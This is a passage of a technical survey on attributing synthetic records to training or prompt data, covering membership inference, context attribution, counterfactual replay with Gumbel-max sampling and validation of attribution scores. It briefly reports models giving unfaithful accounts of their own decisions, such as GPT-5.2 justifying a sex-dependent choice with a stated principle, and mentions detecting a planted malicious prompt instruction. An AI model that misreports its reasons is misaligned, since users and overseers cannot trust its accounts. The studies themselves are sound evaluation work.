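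Example rows can also leave traces in the output that an outsider can detect. *Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) generated synthetic versions of 35 tables from 32, 64 or 128 real rows and ran 13 membership inference attacks on each. The AUC of the most successful attack averaged 0.667 for LLaMA 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, 0.620 for TabPFN v2 (a model built for tables) and 0.587 for GPT-4o mini. For three generators trained on the same rows, it was between 0.580 and 0.627, so rows pasted into a prompt were not always easier to detect than rows used for training.

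For LLaMA, the AUC fell from 0.713 with 32 rows to 0.625 with 128. Part of this trend may be noise, because the highest of 13 uncertain AUC estimates tends to exceed 0.5 even if nothing has leaked, and by more when there are fewer rows to test.

### Finding the example that mattered

*Context attribution* gives each part of the prompt a score for its effect on a particular output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from finding the parts that support the output. If a model misreads an example and writes a wrong diagnosis, the example caused the diagnosis even though no part of the prompt supports it.

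Their method, ContextCite, works as follows when the parts are example records.

1. The program makes several copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of the examples left out.
2. For each copy, it calculates the probability p that the model gives to the original output. It can also do this for a single field, given the fields before it.
3. It converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), known as the logit, which has no upper or lower limit.
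4. It fits a formula that predicts the logit by adding up one weight for each example present. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero.
5. The weights are the scores.

Unlike PCE-1, the program never draws a new record, so the probabilities have no sampling error. However, the investigator needs an interface that returns the probability of a given text.

The penalty keeps the number of copies low because an output typically depends on few parts of the prompt. In one case, 32 copies were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. On summaries and answers to questions, ContextCite with 32 copies did at least as well as methods based on the model's attention or gradients, or on similarity of meaning. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time.

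When two examples in the prompt carry the same information, leaving out random groups of examples works better than leaving out one at a time. Suppose the prompt contains the record of the real woman from Marlbeck and the record of a man from another town who also has Addison's disease. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Examples present | Probability of Addison's disease | Logit |
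|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.030 | −3.48 |
| Woman only | 0.028 | −3.55 |
| Man only | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Neither | 0.0002 | −8.52 |

Removing the woman's record alone lowers the probability from 0.030 to 0.020, and removing the man's lowers it to 0.028. Neither seems to matter much, but removing both makes the diagnosis 150 times less likely. A fit to all four rows, without the penalty, gives the woman a weight of 2.7 and the man 2.3. (With two examples, these weights equal the Shapley values.)

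The formula still can't represent the overlap. It predicts a probability of 0.088 with both examples present, almost three times the true figure. For a prompt with only a few suspicious examples, calculating every combination and reporting the table itself is safer.

Later methods include AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, TracLLM, which searches long prompts, and TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested all three along with ContextCite. They fine-tuned three language models on texts about cybersecurity, then asked questions with six supporting passages each, three from the fine-tuning texts and three new. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to be lower. When they used the scores to predict which passages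 came from the fine-tuning texts, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, because the passages still support the answers. But if the question is what the generator would have written without an example, a low score is correct when it would have written the same thing anyway. A low score doesn't rule out that the model used the person's data. If the model had already learned about the Marlbeck woman from a news article, her example record could score close to zero even though the synthetic row described her.

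### Asking the model why

A language model can also answer the question directly, but it never received the random number that picked the diagnosis, so at best it could explain why the diagnosis was likely.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can give correct counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. Seven models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four fields. Each model made a prediction for every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would alter each answer. They then asked the model to name such a change and checked it in a new conversation.

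| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that altered the prediction (income data) | 97% | 36% |
| Changes that were the smallest possible (all datasets) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When not asked for the smallest change, the models made larger changes than necessary. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. The researchers reworded the prediction prompt 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures.

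Tests from 2026 are more favourable, although they measure something less demanding. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on health, income and business records. A second model saw the first model's answer for one record and had to predict its answer for a similar one, with and without the first model's explanation. The benefit of the explanation is

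gain = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. The actual share removed ranged from 11% to 37%. But between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

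Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful, only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points behind the model's own. Most of the benefit may therefore come from what any capable reader could infer from the input and the answer.

Counterfactual explanations improve with model size, at least among smaller models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to edit a film review or a pair of sentences just enough to change their own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Asking the models to identify their reasons first made the edits smaller and closer to the passages people considered important, but less likely to change the classification.

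All these tests used classification. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied longer outputs from GPT-4 Turbo, using its explanation of one output to predict what its output for a similar input would contain. 81–89% of the predicted elements appeared in news summaries, but only 51–59% appeared in medical suggestions. The medical figure is less certain, because the program that split the explanations into elements did so correctly only 57% of the time. Even so, a patient record is more like a medical suggestion than a news summary, because patient records and medical suggestions both depend on knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

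An investigator can still use the model's answer as a hypothesis and test it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that chose between several candidates and explained which one they had ruled out. If a model complained that a film's profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence that did and asked again. (About 32% of the specific complaints were false to begin with, because the profile already contained the fact.)

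The clearest result came from three models choosing between four candidates. Cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were 3.6 times as common as cases where only an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates. The irrelevant sentence also affected choices. With six candidates, adding it to the profile a model had criticized in its output led to more choices of that profile than adding it to one the output hadn't mentioned.

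Editing the part of the prompt that a model cites can seem to confirm its explanation even when a different edit there would have had the same effect. If the model attributes the Marlbeck diagnosis to the third example record, the investigator should replace only the diagnosis in that record and recalculate the probability of the Marlbeck diagnosis. As a control, the investigator should make an equally large but irrelevant change to the same record, such as a different income.

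## Replaying the same random draw with one field changed

Suppose a language model wrote the Marlbeck row, and someone asks whether the woman's income of £38,417 would have been different if the sex field had been "Male". An investigator can't answer this with PCE-1, because it measures how often a property appears over many runs, and the question is about a single run. The investigator has to change the sex, keep the age the model had already written, and work out what the same random numbers would have produced in the remaining fields.

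### Fresh noise and kept noise

Imagine a simpler generator that writes a sex and then one of three income bands, with these invented probabilities.

| Sex | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Male | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The record has sex "Female" and income "Middle". The easiest experiment is to change the sex and let the generator continue with new random numbers, which causal researchers call an *intervention*. Many such runs would show that the change halves the chance of a high income. A single run provides almost no information about this record, because the new income would fall outside the middle band 66% of the time, compared with 70% in a rerun with the sex unchanged.

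A *counterfactual*, in the strict sense, changes the sex but keeps the random numbers, and a record made this way is a *replayed counterfactual*. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) takes the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals from Judea Pearl, who ranks causal questions in three levels, from correlations to interventions to counterfactuals. An intervention produces new, unrelated outputs, while a counterfactual concerns how one past output would have turned out.

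Another option is to switch the noise off. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes this approach for language models that make financial decisions. It treats the noise-free model as a fixed function, changes one detail of the input, such as a racial indicator, and attributes any difference in the output to that detail. This suits a model that makes decisions, but it can miss a lot in a generator. Without noise, the generator above always picks the most probable band, which is "Low" for both sexes, so the test would find no effect. The generator would also never produce the middle-income record that needs explaining.

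### The Gumbel-max sampler

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for reusing the original noise when a language model writes the record. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because the model now starts writing after the sex field, so the first random numbers from that seed, which originally picked the age, would now pick the town.

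Their solution gives each position in the text its own noise. The network computes the probabilities for that position as usual. A *Gumbel-max sampler* then draws a separate random number g for every option and chooses the option with the highest value of

score = ln(probability) + g.

The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate each one by drawing a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). Using this distribution makes each option win with exactly its own probability.

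Here is one draw that gives the middle band for the female record, and the same draw replayed with the sex changed.

| Band | Noise | Log-probability, female | Score, female | Log-probability, male | Score, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 | −0.69 | −0.40 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Middle | 1.70 | −1.20 | **0.50** | −1.08 | **0.62** |
| High | 0.61 | −1.61 | −1.00 | −2.30 | −1.69 |

The middle band wins both times, as it would with any noise that made it win the first time. Changing the sex multiplies its probability by 1.133, compared with 1.12 for the low band and 0.5 for the high band. Its score therefore rises by more than the others, so neither can overtake it. This property, called *counterfactual stability*, means that an outcome can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor.

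Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of space. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the internal state of the random number generator, which takes as few as 16 whole numbers per position, and recreate the noise when they need it. The method requires no extra training and adds almost no computation. Many operators restrict the model to the most likely tokens. The sampler can handle this, but it then no longer guarantees stability.

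Chatzi and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 questions, changed one word in each answer and regenerated the rest. Answers that reused the original noise were more similar to the originals than answers with fresh noise, even when the model could choose only among the most likely tokens. But small changes sometimes had large effects. In one story, changing a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve left the opening intact but turned a sad ending into a happy one. Because the noise was the same, the divergence must have come from the name's effect on the model's probabilities.

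### Inferring the noise afterwards

If nobody saved the noise, an investigator with the model can still draw noise that would have produced the record. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at each position.

1. Draw a score for the option that won. If the probabilities add up to 1, this score follows the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a score for every other option from a Gumbel distribution centred on its log-probability, and cut off at the winning score.
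3. Subtract each option's log-probability from its score, which leaves the noise.

In the table above, step 1 might give 0.50 for the middle band and step 2 might give −0.40 and −1.00 for the others. Subtracting the log-probabilities then gives the noise in the second column. Many other sets of noise also fit, so the investigator should repeat the procedure and report how often the replayed record changes.

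Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study changes to the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and replayed them through the edited model. Only 54.6% of the replayed sentences mentioned Rome. Other details also changed, as in one sentence where the museum's date went from 1308 to 1108 and the person credited went from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

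An investigator could also replay the noise through a model retrained without the real woman's record, to check whether the Marlbeck row depended on it. Her record had quadrupled the probability of Addison's disease. If the age, sex and town come out the same, and the probabilities of the other diagnoses all change by the same factor, the diagnosis disappears in exactly 75% of Gumbel-max replays. When the sampler was unknown, 75% was only a lower bound. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that stability is a more general form of monotonicity, the assumption that made the bound exact.

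Inferred noise is only as good as the model used to infer it. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovered noise from student essays and replayed it through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to produce improved versions that stayed close to the originals. Before Llama was trained on student writing, it assigned low probability to many of the students' words, so the recovered noise mostly made up for the mismatch between the model and the text. The same would happen if an investigator inferred the noise behind a vendor's record using a poor substitute for the vendor's model.

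McNichols and colleagues also multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to control similarity. This scaling is useful for rewriting essays, but the sampler no longer follows the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't show what the model would have generated.

### The census experiment

Chatzi and colleagues applied replay to synthetic people in September 2024. They prompted two language models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, for census data on 50 fictional people, three times each with different seeds. The models often returned the wrong number of people. Llama produced 127 in total, or 114 after the researchers dropped those with an income of zero, and Ministral produced 158.

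Each person had ten fields, in this order: age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education. The researchers changed each person's sex and, separately, replaced their race with each alternative on the list. They then replayed the fields after the changed one with the original noise and compared the results in two ways.

- The *total effect* of sex on income lets every field after sex change. A woman who becomes a man might get a different occupation, and a different income because of it.
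- The *direct effect* keeps the occupation and all the other fields before income as they were, so only the changed sex can alter the income.

For Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the record was changed to "female", and most women's stayed the same or rose when it was changed to "male". Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person to person.

Comparing the original groups would have missed this, because the men and women that Llama generated had identical median incomes. Medians can hide such effects because they depend only on the middle of the ranking. Suppose five women earn £30,000, £40,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £70,000, and would have earned £30,000, £45,000, £50,000, £68,000 and £70,000 as men. Two of the five incomes change, but the median stays at £50,000.

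Race had larger effects in some cases. With Ministral, changing people of any given race to at least one other race significantly changed their average level of education. Native American and Native Hawaiian people would have had more education as members of any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. When the researchers changed Asian Americans to Black or African American, their occupations shifted from science and technology towards the humanities. Llama gave similar results. Since education was the last field, the differences in education include any that arose through occupation and income.

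The samples were small, especially for some races, and the people in a list weren't independent, because the model wrote each one after reading the earlier ones. Both models are now old, and there appears to be no published repeat of the census experiment on newer ones. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), a later audit of fictional people, compared groups instead. It compared the share of women that several models generated in 41 occupations with US labour statistics, and found too few women in occupations dominated by men and too many in those dominated by women. This is good evidence of a stereotype, but it can't show whether a particular fictional engineer would have had a different job as a woman.

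### The answer depends on the sampler

The claim that "most incomes stayed the same" calls for some caution, because a stable sampler tends to keep outcomes unchanged. A common alternative lays the options along a line from 0 to 1, as the sampler that picked the Marlbeck diagnosis earlier did.

For the female record, the low band covers 0 to 0.50 and the middle band 0.50 to 0.80, so a draw of 0.55 gives "Middle". For the male record, the low band extends to 0.56, so the same draw gives "Low". The Gumbel-max sampler must stay at "Middle". Both samplers match the model's probabilities exactly, so no number of ordinary runs could show which gives the right counterfactual.

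The table shows what happens to all the female records when the sex changes.

| Original band | Share of records | Line sampler | Gumbel-max sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | All stay | 99.6% stay, 0.4% move to middle |
| Middle | 30% | 80% stay, 20% move to low | All stay |
| High | 20% | 50% stay, 50% move to middle | 50% stay, 31% move to low, 19% move to middle |
| Records that change | | 16% | 10.2% |

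In both cases the new totals are 56%, 34% and 10%, so the average effect of changing the sex is the same. The samplers differ only in what happens to individual records. In the census experiment, the average change in income therefore doesn't depend on the choice of sampler, apart from chance, but the share of people whose income changed does. Chatzi and colleagues compared how much the text changed under the two samplers and found that Gumbel-max stayed closer to the original, but they didn't repeat the census experiment with the line sampler.

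The line sampler's results also depend on the order of the options. If the middle band came first on the line, its interval would grow from 0–0.30 to 0–0.34, and every middle-income record would stay middle-income. Ravfogel and colleagues consider this a good reason to avoid the line sampler, since the order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary.

The probabilities don't determine the counterfactuals, and in extreme cases they don't constrain them at all. Researchers call this problem *non-identifiability*. Suppose a generator gives a high income to 20% of women and 30% of men. It could give women a high income for draws below 0.2 and men for draws below 0.3, so every high-earning woman would also have had a high income as a man. Or it could keep the same rule for women but give men a high income only for draws above 0.7, so no high-earning woman would have had a high income as a man.

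Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a result from choice theory. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option's log-probability and picks the highest score, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two options. The argument is strong if you accept that description of the sampler, but other stable samplers don't fit it and can give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge research showing that stability sometimes permits changes it was meant to exclude.

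### Beckers's objection

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues from three premises that a counterfactual does not have to keep the original noise.

1. A language model that samples its output is supposed to be random. Its probabilities define it, and the way a particular computer draws from them is an irrelevant detail.
2. The outcome of a truly random process shows only what happened under the actual conditions. It carries no information about what would have happened under different ones.
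3. Every token in a language model's output depends on all the text before it. Once the prompt changes, the model draws every later token under conditions that never occurred in the original run.

It follows that the original output places no constraint on the counterfactual one:

P(output y\* if the prompt had been x\*, given that x produced y) = P(y\* | x\*).

A fresh run on the changed prompt is therefore already a counterfactual, and many fresh runs show the range of what the model might have produced. Anyone who can query the model can do this without access to its sampler.

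The second premise rests on a broader theory of causation under real chance. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024), the same causes can lead to more than one effect, whereas in Pearl's standard models all uncertainty comes from hidden variables. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) presents the theory as a compromise between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Like Dawid, Beckers rejects hidden variables that correspond to nothing real, but agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is possible.

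Beckers also argues that stability hinders explanation, because a method that favours similar outputs makes it harder to find the changes that a counterfactual explanation needs. Gumbel-max also adds a bias that stability doesn't require. In one example with three options, the option that originally won becomes impossible after the change, and the other two have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel-max changes these to 0.35 and 0.65.

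The best reply is that the first premise is false for real machines. The random numbers in the original run came from a seed, so they had definite values. If the operator saved them, there is a fact about what the same program would have written with those numbers and a different value in the sex field.

Beckers anticipates this reply. If the seed comes from the clock, the answer to "what if the record had said male?" could change if the run had also happened on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. An answer that depends on such details reveals little about the model. The reply also doesn't fully support Chatzi and colleagues, whose method replaces the model's usual sampler with one chosen for its stability. Their method describes the original run only if the operator was already using that sampler when the model generated the record.

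These points are persuasive if the question is how the model treats men and women in general. Fresh runs answer that, and they give the same averages as replayed ones. The points are less persuasive for a single record. Beckers considers a model that chooses among 1,000 equally likely values, regardless of which of two inputs it receives. If the values are incomes and the inputs are the two sexes, fresh runs imply a 99.9% probability that a woman's income would have been different had she been a man, even though sex has no effect in the model. Keeping the noise with Gumbel-max gives a probability of zero, which is a much better answer if the question is whether her income depended on her sex.

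Beckers suggests a way to get stability without replaying the random draw. The investigator draws new outputs and keeps only those that meet a stated condition, such as having gained probability by a larger factor than the original did. For an explanation, the condition could instead be that the output differs substantially from the original. Either way, the bias is explicit and doesn't depend on the sampler.

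Shared noise is useful even to someone who accepts the objection, because it makes averages more precise. In the income example, suppose the investigator estimates the fall in high incomes from pairs of records. With separate noise, the variance per pair is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.25. With shared Gumbel noise, one record in ten loses its high income and none gains one, so the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the investigator needs 64% fewer pairs for the same precision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) used shared noise to compare language models on benchmarks and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

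### When the same seed gives a different result

The reply to Beckers depends on a saved seed fixing the output, and on ordinary software it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result. That order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. The resulting tiny shifts in probability can change which token is selected when two have nearly equal scores.

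In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the consequences on school maths problems. Matteson cut a model's solution at a token where the model had nearly chosen another, generated several continuations from each of the two tokens, and compared how often they reached the right answer. Repeating the identical batch of requests seconds later, with the same seeds, changed the conclusion about which token was better in 9–23% of the cases that showed any difference. Most of these changes were between a small effect and no effect, and few reversed which token was better.

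Feeding the saved text back into the model, instead of resuming from its stored internal state, changed the conclusion in a further 14–28% of cases. An investigator who has only a finished record and its seed would have to do this. Matteson also tested software that always adds numbers in the same order, and the disagreement disappeared at all 395 cut points. The cut points were deliberately chosen to be close calls, so the rates for whole records could be quite different. Replaying the record first with nothing changed is a sensible precaution. If the replay doesn't match the original, a difference after changing the sex can't be attributed to the sex.

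Changes in length cause another difficulty, because the method of Chatzi and colleagues ties noise to a position in the text rather than to a field. If the diagnosis in the replayed record is two tokens longer, the noise originally used to sample the first digits of the income is now used to sample part of the diagnosis, and every later field gets the wrong noise. Giving each field its own noise would limit this problem for records with a fixed layout.

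### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Even with the noise in the right place, keeping the same token may not keep the same meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an adventure game. The player meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. A token-level replay with a lion instead of a bear makes "2" more likely, but option 2 is now to face the lion.

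Their method replays the meaning. For a synthetic patient, the meaning could be the income band instead of the exact digits of £38,417.

1. A classifier, or a second language model, assigns the original output to a category, such as "cautious" or "middle income".
2. The method infers the noise behind that category and uses it to predict the category after the change.
3. It samples new outputs from the changed prompt or model and gives more weight to those that fit the predicted category.

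Black-box access is enough if the change is to the prompt, because the method only needs samples from the model. The drawback is that it requires many samples and a suitable choice of categories.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL. They altered the model's internal activations so that it would write about women instead of men, and checked whether the most likely profession changed. It changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. When a language model, rather than the researchers, chose the categories, the figures were 12% and 38%. The change to female pronouns was about equally successful with both methods.

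These figures show that the method works as intended, but not that 4% is closer to the truth than 40%. The method uses the original profession to choose the new one, so it is bound to keep professions more stable. If the altered model gives women different jobs, holding the profession steady hides the bias that the census experiment was meant to detect. An auditor who wants to know whether sex affects income should therefore not use income as the category to preserve.

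### Diffusion models and adversarial networks

In an adversarial network such as CTGAN, the noise is easier to keep because most of it goes in at the start. The operator saves those random numbers, along with the extra noise CTGAN adds for categories, and reruns the network with a different condition. This works for sex only if sex was the condition. If sex was one of the network's outputs, editing it in the finished row doesn't change the other fields, because the network generated them all at once.

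Diffusion models need more storage for replay. TabDDPM draws random numbers at the start and at every denoising step, so fixing only the starting noise leaves much of the result random. The operator has to save all of these numbers. The choice of sampler again matters for categorical fields.

An operator can also compare a model with a retrained version of itself by giving both the same noise, as Serrà and colleagues did in their removal tests on images. Two adversarial networks trained from different starting weights would be harder to compare, because the same random number could affect income in one and age in the other.

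As with language models, the probabilities of these generators' outputs don't determine their counterfactuals. Suppose a network calculates a woman's income as £36,000 + £10,000 × z and a man's as £40,000 + £10,000 × z, where z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. If z is 0.2417, the woman earns £38,417 and would have earned £42,417 as a man. Now suppose a second network calculates women's incomes the same way but men's as £40,000 − £10,000 × z. Because z and −z have the same distribution, both networks produce the same distribution of men's incomes. But in the second network, the same woman would have earned £37,583 as a man, which is less than she earns as a woman.

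## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose an attribution method ranks the record of the real woman from Marlbeck as the most influential. The result is plausible because she shares the synthetic row's town and diagnosis, but a text search would have ranked her record first for the same reason. To find out whether her record mattered, the investigator can retrain the generator without it and see whether the row becomes less probable.

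### Retraining without the named records

Removing records at random also changes a generator, so the test needs a control. If removing 50 named records lowers the row's log-probability by 0.9, and removing 50 random ones lowers it by 0.8, the named records had little more effect than random ones. A stricter control, which helps separate influence from resemblance, removes records that resemble the synthetic row as closely as the named ones but received low scores.

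Attribution methods can fail this kind of test. Luo and colleagues tried deleting influential examples, as discussed earlier, and also counting them double. On four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, neither change reliably affected how often the model declined to answer, and some effects were the opposite of those predicted.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, and also better than rewriting the answers in random examples. This makes the selected examples good places to intervene, but it still doesn't support the original explanation, which is about what the model learned from the examples before they were rewritten.

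### How much two training runs differ

Because training is random, the Marlbeck row's log-probability varies between runs on the same data. Suppose its standard deviation is 1. If the investigator trains one model with the woman's record and one without it, the difference between the two log-probabilities has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, even if her record has no effect, so a fall of 1.4 would not be unusual.

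With n runs on each side, the standard error is √(2/n), so an effect of size d is twice its standard error when n = 8/d². For the woman's effect of 1.4, that is about five runs with her record and five without. For an ordinary patient whose removal changes the log-probability by 0.01, it is 80,000 runs on each side. Even then, the measured effect would be less than two standard errors half the time.

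Reusing the generator's stored starting weights and data order may reduce the noise, but the test still takes a lot of compute. Testing 50 records with 50 seeds takes 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, because each seed also needs a run with nothing removed.

### Comparing distributions over many runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes comparing the full distribution of results with and without a record. *Mean influence* is the change in the average output, and *variance influence* is the change in how much the output varies between runs. *Wasserstein influence* measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it covers both.

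These measures can pick out different records. Suppose generators trained with the woman's record always give her diagnosis a log-probability of −8.5, while those trained without it give −7.5 half the time and −9.5 otherwise. Her mean influence is zero, although her record made the result much more predictable. In the paper's experiments on concrete strength and handwritten digits, only 8% and 11%, respectively, of the training subsets in the top 10% for mean influence were also in the top 10% for variance influence, close to the roughly 10% expected by chance.

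The paper also suggests why attribution methods often fail to predict leave-one-out results. On the concrete data, the predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs. The correlation rose when the researchers averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds per removed record. The methods may therefore be better than single retraining runs suggest. However, the network was small, and in a larger dataset each record would usually have a smaller effect, which would take more runs to measure.

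### The linear datamodelling score

Removing many records at once has larger effects, which are easier to measure. The *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK and which served earlier to test substitute models, makes use of this. For each random subset of the training records, usually half the data, the predicted effect is the sum of the records' attribution scores, with a positive sign for records that support the output. The actual effect is the target quantity after training on that subset, preferably averaged over several runs. With M subsets and no ties, the rank correlation between the two is

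LDS = 1 − 6 × Σ dⱼ² / (M × (M² − 1)),

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. Here is an example with four subsets.

| Subset | Predicted effect | Actual effect | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the score is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. This is weak evidence, because 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four subsets score 0.4 or more. Published tests use more subsets. *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, uses 50 with one model each, and *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* uses 64 with three models each. Researchers also average the score over many outputs, which someone with a single suspicious record can't do. With 50 subsets and one output, a worthless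 method would score between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of tests.

Differences between training runs push the score towards zero, because they scramble the actual ranking. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the formula

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation but is nearly right for ranks in their tests. They estimated λ for three models. The table shows what it would do to a method whose true score is 0.40.

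| Model and data | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Retraining was less noisy for the language models than for the image model, possibly because the language models started from the same pretrained weights each time, while the image model started from random weights. Some low published scores may therefore be due to noisy retraining as well as poor methods.

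Vary and colleagues correct for the noise between training runs by training at least twice on each subset. Suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 10 across subsets, and individual runs on the same subset have a variance of 8. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 4, so the other 6 comes from differences between subsets. A measured correlation of 0.31 is then corrected to 0.31 × √(10/6) = 0.40. With this correction, they reproduced the usual five-run score with half to a fifth as many retraining runs.

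Using few subsets also biases the score. The remedy uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, four of the six pairs agree and two don't, so τ is 1/3. The corrected score is

((M + 1) × LDS − 3τ) / (M − 2) = (5 × 0.4 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

In one test, scores from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as scores from 96 without it. The correction removes only the bias, so a score from four subsets is still mostly due to chance.

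The LDS is a rank correlation, so even an accurate one doesn't measure whether the predicted effects have the right size, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Multiplying every prediction by 100 would leave the score of 0.4 unchanged. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that some influence estimates rank effects well but get their size wrong by a large factor. The size matters if someone claims that a patient's record quadrupled a probability.

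The LDS also assumes that effects add up. Suppose a generator produces a certain detail only if its training data include at least one of records A and B and at least one of C and D. Of the six possible training pairs, four produce the detail, and AB and CD don't. Each record appears in two of the successful pairs, so all four records should get the same attribution score. Every pair then has the same total, which makes the LDS undefined, even though a method that used this rule would predict all six results correctly. Serrà and colleagues consider the LDS's problems serious enough to rely on removal tests instead.

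Chang and colleagues used a check that takes less compute, training the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples. According to *LoRIF* (2026), methods with a higher LDS on GPT-2 also tended to do better on this check. The one method that didn't use gradients fit this pattern least, so the check is more reliable for comparing gradient methods with each other than for comparing them with other methods.

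### Planting a known cause

An investigator can also test an attribution method by planting a known cause and checking whether the method finds it. The cause should be harder to find by text search than the word "BlackMagic" was in the test by Pan and colleagues.

A hospital could instead add 20 invented patients who combine a common diagnosis with a common drug that doctors never prescribe for it. A search for either value alone would return thousands of real patients. The hospital would train one generator with the invented patients and one without. If only the first produces the combination, it learned it from the invented patients, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

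The second generator is essential because a model may not learn from the planted records, or may learn the same thing from other records. A method that succeeds with 20 planted records might still not find one planted on its own.

### The November 2026 test on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same logic to natural text by removing a property instead of planting one. They trained GPT-2-type models on corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing it. They did the same for facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained an additional pair of models for facts on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

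Comparing the paired models shows whether the removed sentences mattered. With the 5.6-billion-token corpus, the removal lowered accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts were harder to remove, and going by the reported accuracies, more than half of those that the full models had learned remained after the removal of every sentence in which the filter could find both names. The models may have predicted them from other associations. A removal test on one patient can fail in the same way if other records contain the same information.

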